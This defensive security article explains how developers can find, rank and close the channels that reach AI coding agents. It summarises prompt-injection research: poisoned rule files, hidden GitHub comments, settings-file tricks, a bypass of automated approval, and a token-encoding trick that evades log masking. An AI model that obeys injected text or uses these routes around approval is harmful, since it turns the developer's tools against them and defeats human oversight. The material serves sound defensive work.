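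In one of Wiz's tests on Claude Code, the link led to Claude Code's settings file. The model's reasoning said so, but the prompt asked only whether to edit `project_settings.json`. Changing a settings file can matter more than changing an ordinary document, because it can open another channel. Suppose the link leads to the developer's own settings, which apply to every project:

| What the attacker adds | In the project's settings | In the developer's own settings |
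|---|---|---|
| A session-start hook | Runs in this project, once trusted | Runs in every project |
| Automatic connection to Remote Control | Claude Code ignores it | New sessions connect as they start |
| Auto mode, for a developer who had chosen Manual | Claude Code ignores it | The classifier replaces the person |

Claude Code accepts the last two settings from the developer's own file, so a disguised edit there bypasses its limits on project files. The edit remains after the developer deletes the malicious project. OpenAI's build workflow had a related weakness, in which one agent could write to the `AGENTS.md` file that a more powerful agent loaded next.

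Wiz and Anthropic disagree about when Claude Code began to warn users. Anthropic says an internal security review led it to add the warning about links in version 2.1.32, released on February 5, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says versions from 2.1.173 onward resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files. Both accounts could be true if the early warning didn't cover every case, but neither company has explained the difference.

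### What does trusting a folder mean?

Anthropic first rejected Wiz's report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is supposed to withstand. It based that decision partly on workspace trust. Anthropic and Microsoft also relied partly on workspace trust when they replied to Forever Security about built-in browsers.

This position has good arguments behind it. Software projects have always contained code that runs on a developer's machine, such as build scripts and tests. A harness can't reliably distinguish a malicious setup script from a useful one, and if it required approval for every command, developers would probably stop reading the approval requests. The decision to run a stranger's code has to fall to someone, and the developer at least knows where the project came from.

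The researchers object that developers can't see what they are agreeing to. Datadog Security Labs calls the judgment hard and perhaps impossible, because a reviewer has to check every hiding place and an attacker needs only one. Wiz argues that approving an edit means little if the prompt names the wrong file, but says it has no definitive answer to how far a tool should protect users from a deceptive project.

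The vendors' argument is strongest for hooks and project MCP servers, provided the dialog makes clear that trusting the folder will run commands from it. The argument can't justify anything that happens before the developer answers, and Anthropic didn't try to defend the two flaws of that kind. GhostApproval is a harder case because the developer did answer a prompt, but Wiz has the better argument. The harness can check where a link leads before it shows the prompt, without guessing whether the project is malicious.

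Vendors sometimes fix flaws that they say aren't their responsibility. In 2026, the security company Pillar found that a malicious MCP server could run code through OpenCode on Windows while the developer was logging in to it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, called malicious MCP servers "outside their threat model" but patched the flaw in version 1.18.33.

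Anomaly didn't publish a security advisory or request a CVE number, which security scanners use to identify vulnerable software. A company that relies on those scanners wouldn't learn that it needed to update. Plugin4Shell also had no CVE number by mid-September, so the same company could still be running a version of Claude Code from before June without any warning that its plugin pins might not work.

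## How can a user find every open channel?

A developer can find every open channel into a coding agent by checking four places: the machine, the repositories, the accounts and the organization. No single command lists them all, because some channels are programs running on the laptop, some are files in a repository, and others exist only in an online account. An organization's settings can also turn some of them on or off.

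Suppose a developer maintains a public website and uses Claude Code on one laptop. Over a few months they have set up nine channels besides the terminal:

| Channel | Where it leaves a trace | Visible in a list of listening ports? |
|---|---|---|
| A script that runs Claude Code on the website's log every night | The laptop's timed jobs | No |
| The VS Code extension's local server | The laptop's listening ports | Yes |
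| Remote Control, which connects automatically | User settings, and claude.ai during a session | No |
| A Telegram channel | The arguments of the running session | No |
| A local webhook receiver | The session's arguments and the listening ports | Yes |
| A routine that a monitoring tool starts with a token | The developer's claude.ai account | No |
| A workflow that runs Claude on new issues | The repository on GitHub | No |
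| A session-start hook in the project | The repository | No |
| A plugin that updates itself | The developer's plugin list | No |

A port list shows only two of the nine channels. The Telegram plugin and Remote Control connect outwards to collect their messages. The routine and the workflow run on other computers. The script, the hook and the plugin don't need a port. A scan from elsewhere on the network would find none of the nine.

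Listing outbound connections doesn't help much either. Remote Control and ordinary sessions both send traffic to Anthropic's API, so a user can't tell from a connection to that address whether a phone can steer the agent.

### The machine

On macOS or Linux, the developer can run these commands while their usual sessions are open:

```bash
# Running agents and their arguments
ps axww -o pid,user,command |
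  grep -E 'claude|codex|copilot|[Cc]ursor|[/ ](agent|bun)( |$)'

# Programs that accept TCP connections
lsof -nP -iTCP -sTCP:LISTEN

# Timed jobs
crontab -l
ls ~/Library/LaunchAgents             # macOS
systemctl --user list-timers --all    # Linux
```

The PowerShell equivalents on Windows are `Get-CimInstance Win32_Process`, `Get-NetTCPConnection -State Listen` and `Get-ScheduledTask`.

The process list is the best place to find channels that the developer turned on for one session, because a session's flags don't appear in any settings file. In Claude Code, the flags to look for are `--channels` and `--dangerously-load-development-channels`, which Anthropic leaves out of `claude --help` during the research preview. A shell alias may also add a flag every time the developer types `claude`, so the shell's startup files are worth checking too.

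In the example, the Telegram plugin has also stored a bot token in `~/.claude/channels/telegram/.env`, which shows only that someone configured the plugin. The `--channels` argument shows that someone requested the plugin's messages for the current session. The `/mcp` command can't confirm that the channel is open, because the plugin's server can connect and offer tools even where an organization has blocked its incoming messages.

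Remote Control is harder to spot. A search for `remote-control` misses a server started with the short form, `claude rc`. It also misses auto-connect, because that session looks like an ordinary `claude` process. The developer can look for `remoteControlAtStartup` in `~/.claude/settings.json`, but if the setting is missing, the default may still connect the session. Running `/remote-control` is a risky way to check, because it opens a status panel in a connected session but starts a connection in any other. The `/rc active` indicator and the session list on claude.ai are safer places to look.

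The port list should include the webhook receiver on port 8788 and the editor's server on a random port, usually under the editor's name rather than Claude's. According to a SkillsMP summary of Anthropic's documentation, the editor's server doesn't appear in `/mcp`, and its token is in `~/.claude/ide/`, in a file that only the developer's account can read. Without administrator rights, `lsof` may miss other users' programs.

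Cron entries can reveal a script that runs for two minutes at night, which a process list taken at noon won't show. The entry may name only a file such as `triage.sh`, which the developer then has to open. A transcript from 2 a.m. can also lead the developer to a job they had forgotten. Claude Code writes transcripts under `~/.claude/projects/` and deletes them after 30 days by default, but a headless run with `--no-session-persistence` leaves none.

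Several other places on the laptop can hold an agent or its instructions:

- **Background sessions.** The `claude agents` command shows what each session is doing. Anthropic also documents a folder, `~/.claude/sessions/`, with one small file for each running session, which the developer can compare with the process list.
- **Desktop tasks.** The Scheduled page in Claude Desktop lists local tasks and cloud routines together.
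- **Plugins.** The `/plugin` command opens the plugin manager. In VS Code, the same information is in a dialog that gives the scope of each plugin and has a separate tab for marketplaces.
- **Mods.** A plugin may contain a mod, code that extends Claude Code itself. Anthropic's index of its documentation says a mod can run work on a timer and message other sessions. The operating system's list of timed jobs wouldn't include such a timer.

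Link handlers are also easy to miss. Claude Code registers `claude-cli://` links once the developer has sent something in an interactive session, without a separate installation step. The VS Code extension has its own links, beginning with `vscode://anthropic.claude-code/`, and Anthropic's *Open Claude Desktop with a link* describes `claude://` links that can come from a website, a script or another app. The `disableDeepLinkRegistration` setting applies only to `claude-cli://`, so finding it in a developer's settings doesn't show that the other two are off.

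### The repositories

Before checking repositories, the user needs a list of projects. According to Anthropic, Claude Code records the folders a developer has trusted in `~/.claude.json`. This record is incomplete because, for example, Claude Code never saves trust for the home folder, and `claude purge` deletes a project's entry.

In each project, this command finds most of the files that can instruct an agent or start a program:

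```bash
git ls-files -co |
  grep -E '(^|/)\.(claude|codex|cursor|vscode|github)/|(^|/)(CLAUDE|AGENTS|SKILL)\.md$|(^|/)\.mcp\.json$'
```

The `-co` option includes files that git doesn't track, such as a developer's personal settings for the project. The pattern matches whole folders because products keep adding new kinds of files to them.

Some matches will be harmless. The developer should open every file that defines a hook, a local MCP server or an environment variable, then read any script it refers to. In the example, the settings file contains only `./scripts/setup.sh`, so the developer has to read that script to learn what runs at the start of a session.

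Claude Code can show what it has loaded, but its commands have gaps:

| Command | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| `/context` | Instruction files, skills and tools in the current session | A `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder, which loads only on demand |
| `/hooks` | Hooks that the session has loaded | A hook inside a skill that nobody has used in this session |
| `/mcp` | MCP servers and their connection status | The editor's built-in server |

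Anthropic designed these commands to help users work out why something didn't load. They do this well, but someone looking for hidden instructions also needs to know what could load later.

Workflows need a separate search because the copy on the laptop may be out of date or on another branch. GitHub runs issue-triggered workflows from the default branch, so after `git fetch` the developer can search that branch directly:

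```bash
git grep -nEi 'claude|codex|copilot|gemini' origin/HEAD -- .github/workflows
```

For each match, the developer should check which event starts the workflow and whether people without write access can trigger it. In the example, the line `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` lets anyone with a GitHub account start the agent. The search can miss workflows that run an agent through a script or a shared workflow, because they may not name the agent. The developer should also search repositories they maintain but haven't cloned, since those workflows run anyway.

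### The accounts

The routine leaves nothing on the laptop. It appears at `claude.ai/code/routines`, where its page shows the prompt, repositories, connectors, triggers, API tokens and past runs. Anthropic's April documentation also gives a terminal command for listing routines, `/schedule list`. That list shows no next run time for a routine that starts only on API calls or GitHub events, so a developer who skips entries without a date would miss the routine in the example.

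The page shows that the routine has a token, but not who holds a copy. Anthropic displays each token only once, so the developer has to look for copies in the systems that use it. In the example, those are the monitoring tool and perhaps an old deployment script that someone copied the token into.

Remote Control sessions are in the session list at `claude.ai/code`, with a computer icon and a green dot when they are online. An unnamed session's title may begin with the computer's hostname, which helps the developer notice a second connected machine.

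The Trusted devices list at `claude.ai/settings/account` shows the name, platform and enrollment date of each device enrolled in Trusted Devices. That feature is off in the example, so a device could have access even if the list is empty.

The developer should also check the connectors on their claude.ai account and the installed apps, authorized apps and personal access tokens on their GitHub account. A repository event can start a routine only if the Claude GitHub App is installed. If it is, the list of routines shows whether any of them start this way.

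### The organization

An administrator can see which settings the organization saved, but a laptop may be using different ones. The `/status` command shows which settings sources are active in a session. In version 2.1.248 and later, `claude doctor` also shows whether settings from Anthropic's servers loaded, the organization has none, the download failed, or Claude Code skipped the download.

Organizations can deliver Claude Code's managed settings from Anthropic's servers or place them on each computer. By default, Claude Code checks the servers first, uses the first source that contains at least one policy setting, and ignores most of the settings in the other. If an IT department puts a deny rule in a file on every laptop, the rule can stop applying when an Owner later saves one unrelated setting in the claude.ai console, even though the file hasn't changed.

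Settings that the organization places on laptops also don't reach Anthropic-hosted cloud sessions, so they don't limit the routine in the example. On some first launches, Claude Code opens the session before the server settings arrive, so an inventory taken immediately could differ from one taken a minute later.

Owners can see whether the organization allows a feature. The switch for channels is under the organization's Claude Code settings, and the switches for routines and Trusted Devices are under Capabilities. These switches don't show who uses each feature. Routines belong to individual accounts, so each member has to check their own list.

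The same passes work for the other products, although the places differ:

| Pass | Codex | Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | `codex exec` and `codex app-server` processes, and any `--listen` address | `copilot` processes, remote control, and `COPILOT_ALLOW_ALL` in the shell's startup files | `agent` processes and any running tunnel |
| Repositories | `AGENTS.md`, `.codex/config.toml` and workflows | Workflows, automations and the setting that limits who can trigger them | Rules files and workflows |
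| Accounts | Cloud tasks, connected phones and other connected machines | Synced sessions, and tokens that can start the cloud agent | Cloud agents and automations |
| Organization | Managed configuration, including hooks | Policies for remote control and syncing | The headless setting and service accounts |

A checklist like this goes out of date quickly. In April, *Claude Code Routines* (Vaughan, 2026) described Codex's triggers as limited to GitHub Actions and manual starts. A month later, OpenAI let developers steer Codex from a phone, which a checklist based on that description would have missed.

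### Can the agent do the inventory?

Asking the agent is a good way to find possible open channels. It can run the commands above, follow a cron entry to a script, and explain what an unfamiliar hook does. It may also notice a connection between two files that a developer might overlook.

The agent's answer is not proof, partly because the agent may be unable to see everything. A sandbox can hide processes or files, and account pages are not stored on the laptop. The answer may also include checks the agent never ran. Worse, a hostile instruction file could contain an instruction to leave one channel out of the report, and the developer would then be relying on the program whose instructions they are trying to check.

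Starting Claude Code with `--safe-mode` reduces this risk by turning off `CLAUDE.md` files, skills, plugins, MCP servers and most hooks, though some of an organization's managed hooks still run. The agent can still read hostile text while it searches the project, so the developer should use its report to decide where to look, then run the important commands themselves in another terminal.

What the developer is checking may also affect the interface they use to check it. Anthropic lets a plugin with a mod change some of what Claude Code displays in the VS Code panel, and a label names the plugin when it does. Output from `ps` or `lsof` in an ordinary terminal doesn't pass through that panel.

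Claude Code also has a built-in audit, `/doctor`, which users can run as `/checkup`. According to mcp.directory's *Claude Code /checkup*, Anthropic rebuilt the command in July 2026. It examines instruction files, skills, MCP servers, plugins, hooks and the history of denied permissions, then proposes changes and waits for confirmation. In the example, it would probably report the project hook and the plugin. The list doesn't include cron jobs, routines, GitHub workflows or the devices signed in to an account. Because the command is mainly a cleanup tool, it may not report a channel that works perfectly.

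Other tools cover other parts of the search, but none covers all four passes. The session list in VS Code can show Claude Code sessions running elsewhere on the machine, including in a terminal. The scanner from Aikido, the company that named PromptPwnd, looks for dangerous workflows, which a port scanner can't detect.

### Ranking the nine channels

With a list, the developer can decide which channels to deal with first. The table shows the answers to the five questions from the start for each channel. These answers apply if the interactive session uses auto mode, the nightly script allows every shell command, the webhook receiver doesn't check senders, and Trusted Devices is off.

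| Rank and channel | Who can send? | What is the gate? | Where does the agent run? | What can it do? | Does a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly script | Anyone who can put text in the website's log | None for log text | The laptop | Run commands as the developer | No |
| 2. Issue workflow | Anyone with a GitHub account | None beyond the account | A GitHub runner | Run commands, edit issues and alter the build cache | No |
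| 3. Webhook receiver | Local programs, and web pages in many browsers | None | The laptop | Use the open session's tools | Rarely, because a classifier reviews most actions |
| 4. Routine | The monitoring tool, and visitors whose text gets into an alert | A token for the tool, none for quoted text | Anthropic's cloud | Change code and use the routine's connectors | Rarely |
| 5. Plugin | Its publisher, or someone who takes over the publisher's account | The original decision to install it | The laptop | Run code as the developer and instruct the agent | No |
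| 6. Project hook | Anyone who can get a change into the repository | Code review and one trust decision | The laptop | Run a script as the developer | No |
| 7. Remote Control | Anyone signed in to the developer's claude.ai account | The login | The laptop | Use the session's tools and change some settings | Rarely, and the remote sender can answer |
| 8. Telegram | Anyone using the developer's Telegram account | The sender allowlist | The laptop | Use the session's tools | Rarely |
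| 9. Editor server | Programs running as the developer | A token | The laptop | Exchange editor information with the session | Depends on what the session does next |

The ranking sorts channels first by whether strangers can reach them, then by what the agent can do for those strangers. The nightly script comes first because a website visitor can supply text to an agent that has an unrestricted shell on the developer's laptop. The issue workflow has just as little protection, but its runner doesn't contain the developer's SSH keys. It can still cause serious harm if a release workflow uses the same build cache, as Cline's did.

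The webhook receiver is easier to reach than the routine, because an attacker only needs the developer to visit a web page in a browser that allows the request. To reach the routine without its token, the attacker has to trigger an alert that quotes their text.

The plugin and the hook are harder to rank because few people can change them, but those people don't need to trick a model. The example puts them in the middle because the developer knows the plugin's publisher and the team is small. The plugin could reasonably move to the top if its publisher were unknown, and so could the hook if dozens of people could merge changes to the project.

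The last three channels require an attacker to take over an account or already be running software on the laptop. Remote Control ranks above Telegram because it also gives access to the transcript and some settings. The editor server comes last because a program that can read its token can usually read the developer's other files too.

Ranking each channel separately can hide how channels combine. In the example, the webhook receiver, the Telegram plugin and Remote Control all reach the same session. The inventory should record which channels share a session, because moving the webhook receiver to a separate session may matter more than the difference between ranks 3 and 8.

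### Confirming a channel with a harmless message

A setting shows what should happen, and a test message can show whether it does. For the webhook receiver, the developer can send this from the laptop:

```bash
curl -d "Channel test. Reply with one word and take no action." http://127.0.0.1:8788
```

If the channel works, the message appears in the Claude Code terminal with an arrow and the channel's name. Asking for "no action" doesn't restrict the agent, so the developer should run the test in an empty folder and give the session few permissions.

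The developer should then test that the gate rejects other senders, because a successful message from an approved sender doesn't show that strangers are blocked. For Telegram, they can send a message from their own account, then one from a second account that isn't on the allowlist. The order matters because the plugin drops unapproved messages silently. If the first message arrives and the second doesn't, the allowlist is probably working. If neither arrives, the session may be closed.

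A developer can check whether Remote Control is open by opening the session from the phone and asking for the name of the current folder. To check link handlers, the developer can paste `claude-cli://open` into a browser's address bar. If the handler is active, Claude Code opens in the home folder with an empty prompt.

A routine has no equivalent test. The "Run now" button carries out the saved prompt, which may change code or post to Slack under the developer's name. Reading a past run is safer. If no past runs exist, the developer can create a temporary routine with no connectors and a prompt that asks for one word. The developer should first test an issue workflow in a private copy of the repository without the real secrets, because the test starts the same agent that an attacker would.

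A hook doesn't take messages, so reading its script is enough. A plugin's record should include its publisher, its current version and whether it updates in the background.

### When to repeat the inventory

A list of open channels can become outdated during a session, because Claude Code applies most changes to its settings files after a brief delay, without a restart. This is true even if the project's `.claude` folder didn't exist when the session began. A developer who pulls a colleague's branch into an open session should therefore check the changed files before continuing.

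Other changes can happen while nobody is using the laptop. A plugin may update, an Owner may change the default for Remote Control, or a colleague may copy a routine's token into another tool. For about four hours after a developer stops a server, running `claude remote-control` again in the same folder can bring back the sessions it was serving.

A full inventory once a month is reasonable for a laptop like the one in the example. The developer should also repeat the relevant pass after these events:

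- For a new agent, editor extension or plugin, repeat the machine pass.
- For a new repository or a change to its agent files, repeat the repository pass.
- For a lost device or a suspected stolen login, start with the account pass, because someone else may be using the channel at that moment.
- For a new employer, plan or login, repeat the organization pass, because different features may be allowed.

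The second inventory takes less time if the developer saves the first one and compares them. The saved copy should contain the names of settings, files and processes, with any tokens removed. Process arguments and transcripts can contain passwords, and an attacker who found the inventory could use any that were copied into it.

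## Which channels can be closed or narrowed, and how well do the limits hold?

A developer can remove an open channel, restrict who sends through it, reduce what the agent can do, require approval for its actions, or record what happened. These measures stop different attacks, so most channels need more than one.

### Removing a channel

Removing a channel stops every attack that arrives through it, including attacks that exploit flaws nobody has found yet. The developer also loses whatever the channel was useful for, so the easiest channels to give up are those that duplicate another. In the example with nine channels, Telegram and Remote Control both let the developer steer the laptop from a phone. With Trusted Devices turned on, Remote Control is probably the safer one to keep, because a stolen login alone normally isn't enough to use it.

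Removing a channel doesn't revoke the credentials it used or exposed. Cline's exposed publishing token, for example, still worked after the team deleted the vulnerable workflow. A developer who removes the Telegram plugin should also revoke its bot token.

### Managed settings

A developer can close channels on their own laptop one at a time. An organization with hundreds of laptops needs managed settings, which take precedence over a developer's own. Anthropic ranks the places where Claude Code looks for them:

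1. Anthropic's servers, or a gateway that the organization runs
2. A macOS configuration profile or a machine-wide Windows registry value
3. A `managed-settings.json` file in a system folder
4. A Windows registry value that the user can change

By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the first source that contains a policy. Since version 2.1.242, an organization can combine the first three sources by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in its highest-ranked source. Merging also brings in hooks and allow rules from the lower sources, so it is suitable only if administrators control all of those sources.

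Developers can add their own permitted tool calls to those in a managed list unless the organization sets `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`. With that setting on, Claude Code also ignores developers' deny rules, so an administrator has to copy any useful ones into the managed policy.

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* lists the main controls for plugins and channels:

| What to close | Managed control | What stays open |
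|---|---|---|
| Remote Control | An Owner's switch for the organization, or `disableRemoteControl` on one device | With the Owner's switch, connected sessions on versions before 2.1.286 |
| Chat messages and webhooks | `channelsEnabled` | The channel server still connects and offers its tools |
| Unapproved plugin marketplaces | `strictKnownMarketplaces` | New versions of plugins from approved marketplaces |
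| Plugins and MCP servers named on the command line | `disableSideloadFlags` | Those installed in the usual way |
| Hooks, skills and MCP servers in a project | `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` | `CLAUDE.md` files, and anything an installed plugin supplies |

After an Owner turns off Remote Control, a connected session stays connected until it next refreshes the organization's policy, which happens about once an hour. An Owner responding to a stolen login should therefore also have the developer end the session by hand.

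An administrator can block channels by leaving `channelsEnabled` unset, which blocks both approved plugins and development channels. Anthropic warns that if the administrator instead sets the list of approved plugins, `allowedChannelPlugins`, to an empty list, a developer can still load a channel with `--dangerously-load-development-channels`. The list requires `channelsEnabled` to be `true`, so an organization that uses it has already turned channels on.

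An unset value has this effect on Team and Enterprise plans, and in organizations that use API keys and deploy managed settings. Organizations that use API keys without managed settings get channels by default. These checks don't apply to individual subscribers who don't belong to an organization.

A policy can also fail to load. If the file on a laptop isn't valid JSON, Claude Code refuses to start. But if only the root account can read the file, and no other managed source supplies a policy, sessions start without it. An administrator who tightens the file's permissions too far can turn the policy off. The `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting makes Claude Code wait for the latest settings from the server before it starts. This closes the gap on first launch described earlier, but developers can't start Claude Code if the download fails.

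### Controls in Copilot, Codex and Cursor

Copilot lets administrators control remote sessions on each device. GitHub's *Limit remote control to managed devices* describes three modes: `disabled` blocks remote control, `enabled` allows it without restriction, and `requireSSO` requires authorization through the organization's single sign-on.

Administrators can apply the mode to user accounts through a GitHub repository, to particular devices through device management software, or to any machine that receives a settings file. A company that relies only on device management would not cover a developer's personal laptop. The older enterprise policy, which controls whether users can use remote control at all, doesn't have that limitation.

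The closest controls in Codex and Cursor were described earlier. In Codex, they are leaving phones unpaired and keeping the app server on its default transport. In Cursor, they are the headless switch and the network restrictions for cloud agents.

### Restricting senders

Checking the sender stops strangers from giving the agent tasks directly, but it doesn't stop someone who has taken over an approved account or a stranger whose text arrives in a message from a trusted service.

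Some projects also coordinate their agents through hidden text on GitHub, a channel that may have no sender check. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text directed at AI. Two thirds were messages that projects used to coordinate their own agents, such as a note from one agent claiming a task so that others would leave it alone.

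Forty-seven of those notes recorded an approval, a pull request that was ready to merge, or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can type the same text. Nakibly and Babo didn't find an attack that copied a project's own notes, and they didn't test whether the programs that read the notes check who wrote them. A project that relies on such notes should accept them only from its own accounts.

### How often do injected instructions work?

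Once a stranger's text reaches the model, the outcome depends partly on whether the model follows the instructions in it. Published attack success rates range from zero to over 80%, largely because the researchers tested different things.

Some of the highest attack success rates come from *Your AI, My Shell* (2025). Liu, Zhao and colleagues put 314 malicious instructions into project rule files, then asked Cursor and GitHub Copilot to refactor projects according to those files, with approval prompts turned off. The editors ran the attacker's command, or a close match, in 41.1% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the editor, model and project.

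On one project, attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. The harness therefore seems to matter even when the model is the same, although Liu and colleagues ran each test only once. The conditions favored the attacker, because the request told the agent to follow the poisoned file and nobody could refuse a command. Loose scoring probably had little effect on the result, since two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 90% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole malicious action.

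Maloyan and Namiot's January 2026 review of 78 studies takes its attack success rates from other papers without repeating the experiments. It uses its figure of over 85% in two ways. In the abstract, the figure is how often attacks get past defenses. Elsewhere, it is the share of attacks that compromise at least one product, even if they fail on the others. The review also reports data theft as the most successful kind of attack in the 2025 tests, at 84%, although it was the least successful in the original results, at 55.6%.

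In the review's comparison of six injection detectors, earlier evaluations had found that fewer than 12% of attacks got past each one, but 78% to 93% got through when attackers adapted to the detector. A detector's success against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who can keep trying.

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub against five models from 2026. Four models never carried out the injected instruction, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried it out in eight cases, or 19%. Removing HTML comments reduced this to zero, because all 43 attacks were hidden in them. The filter takes little effort, but it also removes a project's legitimate notes to its agents and leaves visible text untouched.

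The test recorded only one response per attack and used imitation tools, so it couldn't detect attacks that take several steps. Some of the apparent resistance came from models that gave no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave none for 22 of the 43 items, and for six even after the researchers removed the hidden text.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports another improvement, citing Anthropic's own documentation. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. That is a low risk for one developer, but an attacker who can send the same text to thousands of agents needs only a few to follow it.

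An agent can also do harm without following any injected instruction. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, put malicious code into copies of 20 real repositories and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the code sent out a planted secret.

| Task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
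| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Running the tests was the most dangerous task because the malicious code was in a test file, so the agent ran it by doing what the user asked. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn users more often, but the warning often came after the code had run, and the rules didn't clearly reduce the thefts.

### Why a client setting isn't enough

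Reducing authority limits the damage from both injected text and malicious code, but only if the limit covers the program that does the harm. Denying Claude Code its web-fetching tool, for example, doesn't stop it from downloading a page with `curl` if it can use the shell. Anthropic recommends a sandbox with a list of permitted sites, which the operating system also enforces on shell commands.

Managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so malware on the laptop can bypass them by reading an SSH key itself or starting a different agent. An organization can store the settings where only an administrator can edit them, but that doesn't prevent this bypass.

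The operating system can enforce limits on any program because it checks the account a process runs under each time the process opens a file. If the agent has its own account, the developer can stop it from reading SSH keys and other projects. The agent can still use any local port that doesn't require a login, because loopback connections work between accounts.

A container goes further by giving the agent its own view of the file system and, if the developer sets it up, its own network rules. The agent can use only the folders the developer shares with it, so sharing the whole home folder would undo most of the benefit.

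Suppose a website visitor gets the nightly log script in the example to run a command of their choice:

| Where the agent runs | What the command can reach |
|---|---|
| The developer's account | Every project, SSH keys, cloud logins and the internet |
| A separate account with access to the log | The log, that account's model login, files open to all users, local ports and the internet |
| A container with only the log shared and network access only to the model provider | The log and the container's model login |

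Short-lived credentials are less useful to an attacker who steals them. Cline now uses credentials issued for each workflow run, so a stolen one soon stops working. During the run, a malicious command could still publish a release as easily as a legitimate command could.

### CapScope

A container normally gives every agent inside it the same access. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which can give each agent in a team different permissions. They apply it to the attack described at the start, in which test output contains a fake notice about a changed signing key. The agent that repairs the code needs to edit files, but the agent that runs the tests and reads the notice doesn't.

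CapScope works in four steps:

1. Before any agent reads the project, a separate model call receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and stores it outside the model's context as a fixed limit for the whole task.
3. When the main agent delegates a subtask, CapScope gives the new agent only permissions that fall within that limit.
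4. Before each tool call, CapScope checks the permissions of the agent making the call.

A permission is a pair (*e*, *φ*), where *e* is an effect (reading, writing or executing) and *φ* is a test of the call's arguments. A call with arguments *a* runs only if the agent holds a permission for that call's effect and *φ*(*a*) is true. A delegated permission (*e*, *φ*′) is allowed only if all arguments that pass *φ*′ also pass the test of some permission for the same effect in the task's limit. Permission to write anywhere in `src/` can therefore become permission to write `src/parser.py`, but not the reverse.

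Authority comes from the developer's request, so CapScope doesn't have to determine which text led the model to propose a call, or whether that text was an instruction.

Bouras and colleagues used five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed an injected instruction in one of five locations, such as a README or the test output, and compared four permission schemes. They ran each combination three times with the model Qwen3.5-flash, for 300 runs in total.

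| Permission scheme | Attack succeeded | Bug fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed policy that blocks familiar dangers | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| Limits tailored to the task and shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy barely helped because the attacks used ordinary project actions. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 runs, so most of the protection came from blocking calls. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`. CapScope can fail this way if it grants an agent more permissions than its subtask needs, or if the injected text changes which permissions the main agent requests.

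The main drawback was slower runs. The mean run took more than twice as long as with no limits, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions, and a few very slow runs raised the average. The median run took 208 seconds. CapScope directly caused two of its seven failed repairs by not permitting an edit that the task needed.

The results are promising, but the tasks were small and the researchers tested only one model. Predicting which files an agent needs would be harder for a change across a large project. CapScope also still needs a sandbox, because it doesn't keep files secret or stop malicious code in test files. A permitted search command can read outside an agent's assigned folders, and an agent with permission to run the tests runs whatever they contain, including malicious code like that in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

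### Requiring approval

Approval stops an action if the reviewer can see what it will do and recognizes that it is wrong. It fails when the prompt hides part of a command or when a thief can answer the prompt. It also fails when a command that looks harmless runs malicious code. For example, a request to run the tests looks the same whether or not someone has tampered with them.

To limit prompts, Maloyan and Namiot suggest letting the agent read project files without asking, recording its edits, asking before shell commands or network requests, and blocking access to credentials. This is a sensible starting point, but coding agents use the shell so often that asking before every command could still produce too many prompts. With a sandbox, the agent could ask only before actions outside it, such as publishing a package.

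A classifier can review every call without fatigue, but wunderwuzzi (2026) misled automated approval in a small test published in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. A vendor hired by Anthropic had previously recorded no successful attacks. An organization that wants a person to decide can disable both auto mode and bypass mode in managed settings.

### Recording what happened

A log can show which credentials to revoke and which channel to close after an attack, but it doesn't stop the attack. Claude Code's own transcripts are weak evidence after a break-in, because they are ordinary files in the developer's home folder and a malicious command could change or delete them. An organization should send a copy somewhere the agent can't write.

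For detailed records, Anthropic recommends routing model requests through a gateway. Anthropic supplies one that organizations can run themselves, which logs every request and who made it. It can't record what a program does after the agent starts it, or detect malware that steals files without using a model. Monitoring software on the laptop can fill some of this gap. On Windows, though, it doesn't cover processes inside WSL 2, the built-in Linux environment, unless the organization installs a separate sensor there.

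Logs can also leak secrets. One attack that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub told an agent to encode the workflow's access token, which would get the token past GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs. Anyone who could read the log could then decode it.

After an attack, the team also has to remove the text that caused it. When Nakibly and Babo checked the 43 GitHub attacks again on November 10, 2026, 34 were still online and unchanged. Some were in issues that maintainers had closed, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read it.
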